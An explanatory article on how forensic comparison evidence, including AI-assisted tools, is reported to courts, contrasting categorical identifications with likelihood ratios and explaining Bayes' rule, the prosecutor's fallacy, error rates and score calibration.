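# Categorical and graded conclusions in AI-assisted forensic evidence, and how their uncertainty should be reported to courts

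## What is the difference between an identification and a strength of support?

Forensic comparison is the branch of forensic science that deals with where a trace came from. An examiner compares something of unknown origin, such as a fingerprint on a window frame or a voice on a recorded call, with a sample of known origin, usually from a suspect. The result goes to a court, where the fact-finder (a jury or a judge) weighs it with the other evidence. Software now does part of the comparison, and sometimes most of it, for DNA, faces, voices, fingerprints, bullets, shoe marks and handwriting.

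Results reach courts in two main forms. A categorical conclusion states an outright result, such as "identification", "exclusion" or "match". A strength-of-support conclusion is graded, and tells the court how much the findings favour one explanation over another. The two answer different questions, so a strength-of-support conclusion is not just a more cautious categorical one. Simple arithmetic shows how widely the answers can differ.

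### The source question

Suppose a burglar left a shoe mark on a kitchen floor, and the police have the defendant's right shoe. The source question is whether that shoe made that mark. Forensic scientists frame it as two competing propositions: the defendant's shoe made the mark, or some other shoe did.

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2015) places source questions in a hierarchy in its guideline on evaluative reporting. Below them are "sub-source" questions, which arise when a DNA profile cannot be tied to a particular stain or tissue. Above them are questions about activity (did the defendant kick in the window?) and then about the crime itself. An answer at one level does not automatically carry over to the next. In ENFSI's example, two rare fibres found on a victim are indistinguishable from those of the suspect's jacket. If the alleged struggle should have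 left a large number of fibres, reporting the two without that context could mislead. Sometimes an answer about source is nearly enough. If a large fresh bloodstain is found at the point of entry and the suspect denies ever having been in the building, whose blood it is more or less settles whether the suspect was there.

### What "AI-assisted" covers

Some tools only search for possible matches. An automated fingerprint identification system screens a large database and returns candidate prints for an analyst to examine. Police face recognition software similarly compares a still from a surveillance video with a photo database and returns several possible matches, which an officer treats as leads. According to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), written for US federal judges, fingerprint search systems cannot determine that a particular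 pair of prints has a common source, and no US court had yet admitted face-recognition output as identification evidence at trial.

Other tools compare a single pair of items and return a score for how similar they are. Probabilistic genotyping programs, such as STRmix and TrueAllele, produce a conclusion by modeling a DNA mixture statistically and reporting a likelihood ratio, which is explained below. The National Academies call output "machine-generated" when the program itself produces the conclusion rather than merely storing or transmitting what a person wrote. Such tools do not necessarily use neural networks. They range from fairly old-fashioned statistical models to chatbots, and a court cannot tell from the label "AI" which kind it is dealing with.

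Then there is the examiner who testifies after consulting a tool. Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, sorted the possibilities into six levels, borrowing the idea from self-driving cars:

- **Level 0:** the examiner judges alone. A database search beforehand does not change the level, since the software plays no part in evaluating the pair.
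- **Level 1:** the examiner forms an opinion and may then check it against an algorithm.
- **Level 2:** the examiner forms an opinion and must then check it.
- **Level 3:** the examiner sees the algorithm's output first and forms an opinion in light of it.
- **Level 4:** the output is the conclusion, and the human only makes sure that the tool suits the case and runs properly.
- **Level 5:** no human takes part.

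A 2021 paper put the vast majority of forensic practitioners outside DNA at Level 0 on its scale of how much an opinion relies on software. A witness could say exactly the same sentence at Level 0 and at Level 3, so a court can't tell from the wording how much of the opinion came from the software and has to ask.

### The forms a conclusion can take

Here is the shoe mark again, reported in eight ways. The figures are invented.

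| Form | Example sentence | What the sentence is about |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical conclusion | "The defendant's shoe made this mark." | The proposition |
| Posterior probability | "It is 95% probable that the defendant's shoe made this mark." | The proposition |
| Random-match probability | "The shoe and the mark match; the chance that a randomly chosen shoe would also match is 1 in 200." | The findings |
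| Numerical likelihood ratio | "These findings are 200 times more probable if the defendant's shoe made the mark than if another shoe did." | The findings |
| Verbal likelihood ratio | "These findings are appreciably more probable if the defendant's shoe made the mark than if another shoe did." | The findings |
| Verbal strength of support | "The findings provide moderately strong support for the defendant's shoe, relative to another shoe, as the source." | The findings |
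| Vague phrase | "The mark is consistent with the defendant's shoe." | Unclear |
| Raw score | "The comparison software returned a similarity of 0.87." | The software's own scale |

*Impression Evidence Examinations* (2025), a crime laboratory's working definitions for shoe and tyre marks, requires an identification to have the same tread design, physical size and general wear, plus agreement in at least four "randomly acquired characteristics", the accidental features that a sole picks up in use. The examiner must also not expect to see the same arrangement of detail again. That expectation is an unquantified judgement of how probable the findings would be if another shoe had made the mark. When the examiner then concludes that this shoe made the mark, a statement about the findings becomes a statement about the source.

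The random-match probability is closely related to the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the findings if the first proposition is true, divided by their probability if the second is true. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, explain when the two are equivalent. The features in a clean DNA profile from one person are discrete and do not vary from sample to sample, so a match is certain if the suspect is the source. The top of the fraction is then 1 and the bottom is the random-match probability, so a probability of 1 in 200 gives a likelihood ratio of 200. Most other evidence does vary from sample to sample. Nobody says a sentence in exactly the same way twice, and a shoe does not leave the same mark at every step. For such evidence, the top of the fraction is not simply 1, and the random-match probability alone leaves out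 how probable the findings are if the suspect is the source.

Vague phrases give the court almost nothing to weigh. In *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science*, a primer for lawyers, Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016) compare two reports on a shoe mark. One says the mark "could have come from" the suspect's right shoe. The other says the findings "strongly support" the view that this shoe, rather than an unknown one, made the mark. A court might receive either report, depending on the jurisdiction or the practitioner. The word "match" is similarly vague. The National Academies point out that it can mean either that two patterns belong to the same class (the same brand and tread, for example) or that they come from the same object.

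A raw score of 0.87 is a position on a scale that the developers chose, not a probability of 87%. It has no evidential meaning until someone has worked out how often same-source and different-source pairs produce similar scores.

### Bayes' rule, and what an identification assumes

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

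The prior odds are the odds that the first proposition is true before anyone considers the forensic findings. The posterior odds are the odds afterwards. In symbols, with H₁ and H₂ for the two propositions and E for the findings:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The vertical bar means "given that". The last bracket is the likelihood ratio.

Now give the shoe mark a likelihood ratio of 200 and try it in two cases.

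In the first, nothing else points to the defendant. The burglar could have been any of 10,001 people, the defendant among them, all equally likely. The prior odds are 1 to 10,000. Multiply by 200 and the posterior odds are 200 to 10,000, or 1 to 50. That is a probability of 1 in 51, about 2%. (A head count gives the same answer. If 1 in 200 of the other people's shoes would fit the mark, about 50 of the 10,000 would fit. The defendant is one of roughly 51 candidates.)

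In the second case, other evidence has already made the prior odds 1 to 1. Perhaps a neighbour half-recognised the defendant, who was also selling the stolen laptop the next day. The posterior odds are then 200 to 1, a probability of about 99.5%.

The examiner did the same work and found the same thing in both cases, so "200 times more probable" is equally correct in both. But "the defendant's shoe made this mark" is very likely false in the first case and very likely true in the second. The examiner can't tell the two cases apart by examining the shoe and the mark, because the difference comes entirely from the prior odds, which depend on the alibis, the eyewitnesses, and the number of other people who could have been in that kitchen.

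An identification is therefore a claim about the whole case. It puts the posterior probability at or near certainty, and a posterior requires a prior, so the conclusion depends on prior odds even if the examiner never thought about them. The choice of prior stops mattering only when the likelihood ratio is so large that any sensible prior would lead to the same conclusion. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, a posterior probability of 99.9% requires a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. That may be realistic for a full DNA profile, but for a shoe mark or a voice it is a strong empirical claim, and whether examiners should make it is a separate dispute.

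The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) makes the same point about DNA: a laboratory cannot work out, from the DNA evidence itself, the probability that someone other than the suspect is the source. In the UK, *Probabilities for propositions*, from LRCFS, a forensic research centre at the University of Dundee, treats such probabilities as generally outside the expert witness's role and leaves them to the fact-finder. ENFSI's guideline excludes categorical identifications from its scope because they "go beyond the sole assessment of the forensic findings".

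A likelihood ratio also depends partly on context, because it compares only two particular propositions. If the alternative changes from "an unknown person's shoe" to "the shoe of the defendant's brother, who bought the same pair", the denominator changes, possibly by a lot. Both propositions can also be false, as ENFSI notes, so the percentages above hold only if one of the two is true. An examiner can state these conditions in a report, but the prior odds mostly depend on evidence that the examiner has not heard and, in many cases, should not hear.

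### The prosecutor's fallacy

In the first case, with its 10,000 other people, the examiner testifies that a randomly chosen shoe has a 1 in 200 chance of matching the mark. Counsel then tells the jury, "So there is only a 1 in 200 chance that someone else's shoe made it." That would mean a 99.5% probability that the defendant's shoe made the mark, but the correct figure was 2%.

This is the prosecutor's fallacy, which statisticians call the transposed conditional. It means treating the probability of the findings given a proposition as the probability of the proposition given the findings. The National Academies illustrate the general error with playing cards. The probability that a card is a queen, given that it is a heart, is 1 in 13, but the probability that it is a heart, given that it is a queen, is 1 in 4. The two are hard to confuse with cards. The error is easier to miss with a shoe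 mark, because the mistaken sentence differs from the correct one by only a few words and is correct when the prior odds are even.

People can commit the same fallacy with likelihood ratios. It is correct to say "the findings are 200 times more probable if the defendant's shoe made the mark", but not "it is 200 times more probable that the defendant's shoe made the mark".

The prosecutor's fallacy occurs in real cases, and prosecutors are not the only people who commit it. In *McDaniel v. Brown*, which reached the US Supreme Court in 2010, a DNA analyst, prompted by the prosecution, had presented a random-match probability of 1 in 3 million as a tiny probability that the defendant was not the source. The National Academies also quote a federal appeals court that wrote, in 2014, of a "1–in–7.663 quadrillion chance that it came from someone else".

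The opposite mistake, called the "defendant's fallacy", is to argue that the mark proves nothing because 50 other people's shoes would also fit. In fact, the mark reduced the number of possible sources from 10,001 people to about 51, and raised the odds that the defendant left it from 1 to 10,000 to about 1 to 50. That is far from enough to convict anyone on its own, but it could matter a great deal alongside a neighbour's testimony and a stolen laptop.

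### Putting the ratio into words

Many laboratories use a verbal scale to translate likelihood ratios into phrases. The scale below follows Morrison and colleagues' adaptation of the one in the ENFSI guideline. The last column, added here, applies Bayes' rule to each range, starting from the prior odds of 1 to 10,000 in the first burglary case.

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first proposition relative to the second | Resulting probability, from prior odds of 1 to 10,000 |
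|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | No support for either | 0.005% to 0.02% |
| 2 to 10 | Weak | 0.02% to 0.1% |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | 0.1% to 1% |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | 1% to 9% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | 9% to 50% |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong | 50% to 99% |
| 1,000,000 and above | Extremely strong | 99% and above |

For ratios below the first row, the examiner turns the fraction upside down and reports support for the other proposition.

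The shoe mark, at 200, falls under "moderately strong support". Such a phrase should not be taken as a verdict. The last column shows that when the prior odds are this low, even "strong support" leaves the first proposition with a probability of at most 50%.

The boundaries between categories are conventions. Probability theory does not set 1,000 as the point where support becomes "strong", and another laboratory's scale may put it elsewhere. ENFSI offered its scale "for illustration purposes only" and let laboratories vary the terms and the number of steps. It also remarked that a ratio of 999 differs only trivially from one of 1,001, although the two fall in different categories. Morrison and colleagues call the pairing of words with numbers arbitrary. The categories are also coarse, with "very strong" covering a hundredfold range.

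Under ENFSI's rules, the examiner must settle on the ratio first and then look up the phrase for it, and the report must give at least the ratio's order of magnitude. A laboratory should also use the same scale for every kind of evidence, so that "strong" means the same for glass as for DNA. The report should name the alternative proposition too, because a reader may take "weak support" for the prosecution's proposition as support for the defence's, when it means that the findings slightly support the prosecution's. For US DNA laboratories, SWGDAM (2025), a scientific working group on DNA methods, recommends that the report always give the number, unless the result excludes the person.

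## Should forensic conclusions be categorical or graded?

Most statisticians who work on forensic evidence favour graded conclusions, while most fingerprint and firearms examiners, at least in the US, still use categorical ones. Morrison and colleagues list the Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association, ENFSI and the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales among the bodies that advocate likelihood ratios. Almost no fingerprint examiners appear to have adopted them, according to *A method to convert identification-inconclusive-exclusion to Bayes factors* (Morrison, 2022). The Association of Firearm and Toolmark Examiners (AFTE), the main professional body for firearms examiners, publishes a scale that runs from "identification" through three kinds of "inconclusive" to "elimination". For an identification, AFTE requires marks to agree more closely than marks from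 different tools can.

Two official US reports criticised the examiners but did not fully side with the statisticians. In 2009 a National Academy of Sciences committee objected that fingerprint identifications lacked a scientific foundation. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) took the view that examiners should show their accuracy in tests with known answers, which *A formal approach to qualifying and quantifying the ‘goodness' of forensic identification* (Biedermann et al., 2018) calls a "strongly empirical perspective". PCAST was willing to keep the word "match" if the court also heard how often a match would arise by chance.

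As a compromise, the US Department of Justice's rules on firearms testimony let an examiner conclude that two toolmarks came from the same source, but forbid the examiner to add "to the exclusion of all others". Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026), in *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’*, call this "openly illogical", and it is hard to see how a mark could come from one gun without that excluding every other gun.

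### Prior odds and the cost of a mistake

Making an identification requires prior odds, as the two burglary cases showed, and a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, shows where that judgment enters the decision.

Let p be the probability that the defendant's shoe made the mark. An examiner who says "identification" risks a false identification with probability 1 − p. An examiner who holds back risks missing a true one with probability p. Let C be the harm of the first mistake divided by the harm of the second. Identifying has the lower expected harm only if p / (1 − p) is greater than C, which means:

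**likelihood ratio > C / prior odds**

The shoe mark discussed earlier has a likelihood ratio of 200. If the prior odds are even, an examiner who thinks a false identification is 100 times as bad as a missed one should identify the shoe, but a colleague who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad should not, even though they agree about every feature of the mark. If the prior odds fall to 1 in 10,000, even the first examiner needs a likelihood ratio of more than a million to identify the shoe.

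Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024), in *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, infer that if a police force rarely submits the gun that fired the bullet, its examiner should rarely say "identification", however similar the marks look. Examiners also seldom know enough about a case to judge how serious a mistake would be.

Examiners already favour avoiding false identifications over avoiding missed ones, though. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* describes a test of palmprint comparisons with a false-positive rate of 0.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.5%, and finds the same preference in other studies. That preference may well be sensible, but it is also a judgement about how many guilty people should go free to protect the innocent, which legal systems usually make themselves.

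Prior odds and the consequences of error stop mattering only when the findings would be impossible under the alternative. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is then zero, the ratio is infinite, and any prior above zero leads to certainty. The international standard ISO 21043-4 permits a categorical opinion only when the examiner judges that this condition holds. Kotsoglou and Biedermann accept the logic but deny that examiners can meet the condition, except where there is a small, closed set of candidates and the examiner can test them all.

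Kotsoglou and Biedermann argue that to rule out every other gun, an examiner would have to know the range of marks each one can leave and show that the marks on the bullet fall outside all of those ranges. In practice, the examiner looks at a few candidates, often only the suspect's gun. Kotsoglou and Biedermann call the alternatives an examiner actually considers "relevant" and the rest "silently obviated". There may be millions of guns in the second group, and an examiner who says it is "impossible" that another gun fired the bullet rules them out without anyone having looked at them. A database search doesn't help much, because it only suggests candidates.

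Categorical exclusions are easier to defend. If there is a real difference between a clean DNA profile from one person and the profile it is compared with, the numerator of the likelihood ratio is zero, so the two samples came from different people unless somebody made a mistake. Examiners do make mistakes, even in easy comparisons. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) mentions a 2024 incident at the Rhode Island crime laboratory in which three examiners declared an identification between items whose basic class features differed.

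### The cliff edge

Suppose software scores the similarity of two bullets from 0 to 1, and a laboratory calls anything from 0.80 upwards a match. One pair scores 0.799 and another 0.801. A slightly different photograph could have reversed the two results, yet the court hears "match" only about the second pair. Forensic statisticians call this the cliff-edge effect. A pair that scores 0.99 is also called a "match", just like the pair at 0.801.

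PCAST's proposal has the same weakness. The examiner first applies a threshold and then reports the chance of a random match, so a comparison that barely passes gets the same number as one with near-perfect agreement. Morrison and colleagues prefer a statistical model that uses the measured similarity directly, so that a small change in the findings changes the likelihood ratio only slightly.

Examiners' actual answers show this effect. Busey and Coon (2023), in *Not all identification conclusions are equal*, estimated likelihood ratios for 60 pairs of fingerprints, by a method described below. Two of the pairs had nearly the same strength, with ratios of 5.8 and 6.1. On the traditional three-word scale, 14 of 31 examiners identified the first pair and 16 of 30 identified the second. A laboratory that followed the majority would therefore report an identification only for the second pair.

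Verbal scales of support also have cutoffs, as the ratios of 999 and 1,001 showed. But crossing one changes the wording only from "moderately strong" to "strong", a much smaller change than from "inconclusive" to "identification". A report that gives the ratio itself has no cutoffs.

### How strong is an identification?

The most damaging evidence against the single word "identification" comes from Thomas Busey, a psychologist at Indiana University, and his colleagues. They treat disagreement among examiners as a clue to how strong each comparison is. If everyone identifies a pair of prints, the evidence is probably strong; if opinion splits, it is probably weaker. A statistical model turns that idea into numbers:

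1. Each examiner who compares a pair ends up somewhere on a hidden scale of support for "same source".
2. Thresholds cut the scale into exclusion, inconclusive and identification.
3. The model gives each pair a bell curve on the scale, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and adjusts the curve until the areas between the thresholds match the shares of examiners who gave each answer.
4. The researchers add up the curves of all the same-source pairs, do the same for the different-source pairs, and scale each total to an area of 1. The height of the first total at a pair's μ, divided by the height of the second, is that pair's likelihood ratio.

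The share of examiners who give answer k is Φ((θₖ − μ)/σ) − Φ((θₖ₋₁ − μ)/σ), where θₖ₋₁ and θₖ are the thresholds on either side of that answer and Φ(x) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x. Statisticians call this an ordered probit model.

Busey and Coon applied the model to their own study of 66 examiners and to an FBI study of 169. Aggadi, Zeller and Busey applied it to a study in which 173 firearms examiners compared bullets. The table covers only the pairs that most examiners identified.

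| Comparison | Weakest pair | Strongest pair |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, Busey's examiners | about 10 | about 100,000 |
| Fingerprints, FBI study | about 50 | about 20,000 |
| Bullets | about 5 | about 118,000 |

One fingerprint pair near the bottom of the range has a ratio of 7.7. Of the examiners who compared it, 28 reported an identification, 15 an inconclusive result and 3 an exclusion. If a laboratory's two examiners were both among the 28, the laboratory would report "identification", just as it would for a pair that every examiner identified and that has a ratio above 110,000. In the first burglary case, with prior odds of 1 to 10,000, the probability for the defendant would be less than 0.1% with the weaker pair and about 92% with the stronger one.

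Weak identifications aren't rare. Aggadi and her co-authors list 17 bullet pairs that most examiners identified, and 13 of them have ratios below 1,000. Coon and Busey (2025) conclude in *Quantifying the strength of palmprint comparisons* that the current wording for palmprints may overstate the support by a factor of up to 100,000.

The top of each range is uncertain because when examiners agree unanimously, nothing in their answers limits how strong the evidence could be. The model's assumptions then determine the number, and Busey and Coon think the true value for their clearest pair is much higher. Oddly, the highest ratio in the FBI data, 22,414, belongs to a pair that two examiners wrongly excluded, while a pair that all 28 examiners identified got only 12,571. When the researchers replaced the bell curve with a heavier-tailed distribution, no fingerprint ratio exceeded 1,100.

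The ratios also measure the strength of examiners' judgements, which may be less than the strength of the ridge detail itself. Statistical models that work from minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork, have produced ratios of 100,000 to 10 billion from five to ten minutiae. Busey and Coon reply that a human witness can't use those numbers. Morrison has separately objected that the model behind the examiners' ratios pools many examiners and may not describe the one who testifies. Busey's group answered that they wanted to check the wording of the scales and did not intend their ratios to be used in individual cases.

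Even so, when nearly half of the examiners decline to identify a pair, the evidence is too weak to be reported with the same word as evidence from a pair that convinces all of them, whatever the exact ratio.

Graded wording does not by itself prevent overstatement, however, because an examiner can express a poor estimate in logical form. Face examiners already use phrases of support, and *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026) applied the same model to their answers. The strongest pair had a ratio of between 27 and 506, depending on the test. In two ENFSI tests, which printed a range of ratios beside each phrase, typically about three-quarters of the examiners chose a phrase stronger than the model's ratio for the pair supported. Some of these tests used deliberately hard images, such as aged or masked faces,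 so examiners may do better in ordinary casework.

### What can be said for a flat conclusion

*Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* points out that a verdict concerns the crime, not the source of a mark. A witness who offers only "moderately strong support" is therefore not leaving the job half done, though it can seem that way because detectives have to decide whom to arrest and courts have to reach a verdict. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, leaves both the prior and the threshold for conviction to the judge, who should minimise the expected "justice costs" of a wrong verdict. A categorical conclusion does less harm early in an investigation, when detectives can still check it against other evidence.

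A better argument for categorical conclusions is that anyone can count the mistakes. Researchers can give examiners bullets of known origin and measure how often they wrongly say "identification", which gives the court an error rate it can understand. Several large studies of firearms examiners have reported rates below 1%, and commercial proficiency tests usually produce rates of 1% or less.

In 2023, Collaborative Testing Services, a commercial provider, published a bullet test in which examiners compared four questioned bullets with samples from a known gun. The gun had fired none of the four. One bullet was easy to eliminate, but 19.2% of the answers on the other three were false identifications. AFTE investigated and blamed the examiners' decisions. Some had let irrelevant expectations influence them, some had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive results and guessed,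 and some had mistaken a lack of disagreement for agreement. Scurich and Albright see deeper problems in the discipline and in the design of its tests, which are often so easy that they don't distinguish good examiners from bad ones. The provider's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make tests easier.

The error rate in the same test depends heavily on how inconclusive answers are counted. About half of the answers on the three harder bullets were "inconclusive". Of the remaining 433 answers, 161 were wrong, or 37%. Including the inconclusive answers in the total, without counting them as errors, roughly halves that rate. Both rates are correct, and a court that hears only one of them may be misled. Neither is the probability of a mistake on the particular bullet in the case, because an error rate is an average over easy and hard comparisons.

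Error rates can also be used to assign a likelihood ratio to each categorical answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that an examiner says "identification" for 60% of same-source pairs and 0.1% of different-source pairs in a suitable test. That answer then has a likelihood ratio of 600. If the examiner says "inconclusive" for 30% of same-source pairs and 40% of different-source pairs, that answer has a ratio of 0.75, which slightly favours a different source. Morrison proposes a more careful version that converts the three traditional answers into calibrated Bayes factors, which are closely related to likelihood ratios. The examiner works much as before, but the cliff edge remains, because a borderline identification and an obvious one still receive the same value.

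Morrison designed the method partly around examiners' training and habits, because he suspects that they resist likelihood ratios as too radical a change. A survey of fingerprint examiners, summarised in CSAFE's *Mt. Everest*, likewise found that many were worried about probabilistic reporting. These concerns are a good reason to introduce probabilistic reporting gradually and with proper teaching, but they do not affect whether an identification is justified.

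The most sophisticated argument for categorical conclusions accepts that an identification is a decision and asks the examiner to justify it as one. Biedermann and Vuille's *Understanding the logic of forensic identification decisions (without numbers)* describes a movement among forensic scientists to present conclusions this way, though its members disagree about what "decision" means. If taken seriously, the idea would require a laboratory to publish its assumed prior odds and its value of C, the relative harm of a false identification. A defence lawyer could then object that the laboratory had assumed even odds when the client was one of 10,000 people.

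Publishing everything that goes into a categorical decision would be an improvement on an unexplained "identification". But a laboratory that did this would also have published the likelihood ratio, and the court could use that and ignore the rest. Biedermann, who did much to develop the decision-theoretic account, argues with his co-author Kotsoglou that the legal system should set the values used in the decision. He does not use the account to justify letting experts decide, and the analysis therefore supports a graded report.

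### Objections to likelihood ratios

Some lawyers think that likelihood ratios conflict with the presumption of innocence. Sallavaci (2025), in *Algorithms on Trial*, traces this complaint through writing about DNA software, where critics say that the ratios "usurp the jury's function" and weaken the prosecution's burden of proof. Part of the worry is that Bayes' rule requires prior odds of guilt, and a juror who starts with any such odds, however small, seems to suspect the defendant from the outset.

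The ratio contains no prior odds, so an examiner who reports it has assumed nothing about guilt. The presumption of innocence cannot require prior odds of zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is zero, and no evidence could then convict anyone. Prior odds of 1 to 10,000 give the defendant the same starting probability as anyone else who could have been in the kitchen. Sallavaci concludes that the critics misunderstand what forensic evidence can do, how experts reach graded opinions, and how far the presumption extends. The complaint would be stronger against an expert who assumed even odds without saying so and reported a 99.5% probability, and stronger still against one who reported an identification.

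Part of the objection still holds, because a likelihood ratio needs an alternative proposition and a defendant has no duty to offer one. If the defence stays silent, the laboratory has to choose the alternative, and it may choose one the defence would never have put forward.

The ratio also depends on the choice of population. Suppose the tread and size of the burglar's shoe would fit 1 in 200 shoes across the country, but 1 in 20 in a town where the main employer issues the same boots. If the defendant's shoe would certainly leave such a mark, the ratio is 200 for the country and 20 for the town. The appropriate number for the jury depends on who could have committed the burglary. The parties may dispute that, so an examiner may have to report both numbers.

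An identification, like a ratio, requires the examiner to decide which other shoes are relevant, and Kotsoglou and Biedermann note that there is no agreed forensic rule for doing so. But a ratio comes with a stated population, which the defence can challenge.

The strongest objection is that many likelihood ratios are not based on data. Where no statistical model exists, ENFSI's guideline lets an examiner estimate the two probabilities by judgement and divide one by the other. Morrison and colleagues cite an experiment in which handwriting examiners estimated how common particular features were, and their estimates differed from the measured frequencies by an average of 20 percentage points. An error of that size can badly distort a ratio. If a feature occurs in 5% of writers and the examiner guesses 25%, a ratio that should be 20 is reported as 4. The opposite mistake would overstate the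 ratio by the same factor.

The objection is a good reason to distrust a precise-looking number until someone has tested the method or person that produced it. It doesn't justify returning to categorical conclusions, because an examiner who says "identification" relies on the same kind of guess and hides it.

Software could supply the missing data if its designers don't build in another threshold. In 2022 Biedermann criticised machine-learning research that treats source attribution as "identification". *A strawman with machine learning for a brain*, a published reply, agreed with him about identification but objected to his defining standard machine learning as a technique for producing categories. The same methods can produce likelihood ratios, and a growing number of studies calibrate those ratios and test them under casework conditions.

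## How does software arrive at a strength of support, and how is it checked?

Software that compares two items usually measures features of each, compares the measurements to produce a raw score, and converts that score into a likelihood ratio. The conversion and every later check on the result rely on pairs of items whose true source is known. How far a court can trust the likelihood ratio therefore depends on how many of those pairs were used and how closely they resembled the items in the case.

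### From features to a raw score

Suppose a face-comparison program receives a still from a shop's camera and a police photograph of the suspect. A neural network turns each image into a list of several hundred numbers, having been trained to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person. The program measures how similar the two lists are and returns a score of 0.98.

Other forensic fields use different features. In *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) compared blog posts of about 1,000 characters by 2,287 authors. Five of their systems count details of style, such as pairs of adjacent characters or the character that follows a comma. Two more use language models to turn each post into a list of numbers, then score a pair of posts by the angle between their lists. For glass, a laboratory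 can vaporise a speck of each fragment with a laser and measure the elements in it.

### What a score of 0.98 is worth

To interpret the score of 0.98, the developers run the program on many pairs of photographs that they already know come from the same source or from different sources. Suppose 40% of same-source pairs and 0.2% of different-source pairs score near 0.98. The likelihood ratio is then 0.40 / 0.002, or 200.

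As with the shoe mark, the probability that the pair shares a source depends on the prior odds as well as the ratio of 200. The score of 0.98 is not that probability. In another program, 20% of different-source pairs might reach 0.98, and the ratio would be only 2.

Counting pairs in a region is crude because one pair more or less can change the ratio substantially. If the developers tested 1,000 different-source pairs, 0.2% is just two pairs. Finding one pair instead of two would raise the ratio to 400, and finding three would lower it to 133. Developers therefore usually fit a curve to all the scores at once.

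The standard curve comes from logistic regression. McCarthy, van Zandwijk and colleagues (2025), in *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones*, set out the procedure for software that infers what a phone's owner was doing, and it works the same way for faces:

1. Fit an S-shaped curve to the scores of the known pairs: **p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w(s − m)))**. Here s is the score, m is the score at which the curve passes one half, and w sets how steep it is.
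2. Read off p for the score in the case. This is the probability of "same source" for a pair drawn at random from the known pairs.
3. Turn p into posterior odds, p / (1 − p).
4. Divide by the prior odds in the known pairs, which are the number of same-source pairs divided by the number of different-source pairs.

Suppose the developers used 1,000 same-source and 100,000 different-source pairs. Around 0.98 there are 400 same-source pairs (40%) and 200 different-source pairs (0.2%), so a curve that fits well there gives p = 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1. The prior odds were 1 to 100, and dividing 2 by 1/100 gives 200 again. The probability of 2/3 applies only to that mixture of pairs, which is unrelated to the burglary or robbery before the court, so Step 4 removes the mixture's effect.

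Logistic regression can also merge several scores into one likelihood ratio, as Ghatpande and colleagues did with their seven systems. It needs little data, because converting a single score requires estimating only two numbers, w and m. But it assumes that equal steps in the score always multiply the likelihood ratio by the same factor, which may not be true of real scores. In *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition*, Brümmer, Swart and van Leeuwen (2014) noted that such straight-line conversions are accurate only over a limited range, and tried more flexible ones.

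One flexible alternative is the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) method, which assumes only that a higher score never means weaker support for "same source". For example, eight pairs known to be different-source (D) or same-source (S) might be ordered D D S D D S S S, from lowest score to highest.

1. Write 0 for each D and 1 for each S, which gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1.
2. Look for a place where the values fall as the score rises. Here a 1 comes before two 0s.
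3. Replace those three values with their average, 1/3, and repeat until nothing falls. The row becomes 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1, 1.
4. Convert the values to odds and divide by the prior odds, as before. With four pairs of each kind the prior odds are even, so the likelihood ratios are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, and then infinity three times.

Eight pairs cannot justify infinite support. PAV gives that result here because no different-source pair in the set happened to score near the top. It follows chance patterns in its data too closely, a problem called overfitting. For casework, Morrison (2021), in *In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics*, recommends a simple curve with few parameters instead. A simple curve can also give unjustifiably extreme ratios at the ends of the score range, where there are few known pairs to constrain it. McCarthy and his co-authors cap their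 ratios for that reason.

A conversion can also be wrong by design. Morrison describes a voice-comparison system whose conversion shifted the scores until 10% of different-speaker pairs scored above zero, which counts as support for "same speaker". That may suit detectives who don't want to miss a lead, but it would mislead a court that took the resulting numbers as strengths of evidence.

### Similarity and typicality

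The face program's score measures how similar the two images are. It doesn't account for how common that type of face is, which can matter a great deal.

Suppose that in two cases, a glass fragment from the suspect's coat agrees equally well with the broken window. In the first case, 1 window in 10 has that composition, and in the second, 1 in 1,000. If the agreement is as good as you would expect from a single window, the likelihood ratios should be roughly 10 and 1,000. A program that scores only the difference between the fragments gives both cases the same score, and therefore the same ratio, somewhere between those two values.

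Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, distinguishes two kinds of system. A feature-based system models the measurements themselves. The numerator of its likelihood ratio expresses similarity (how probable the crime-scene measurements are if they come from the known source), and the denominator expresses typicality (how probable they are in the population of other possible sources). A score-based system first reduces both items to a single comparison score and uses that score as the evidence. Its likelihood ratio can be right on average for all pairs with that score without being tailored to the pair in the case. Morrison is stricter and holds that scores that ignore typicality don't give meaningful likelihood ratios.

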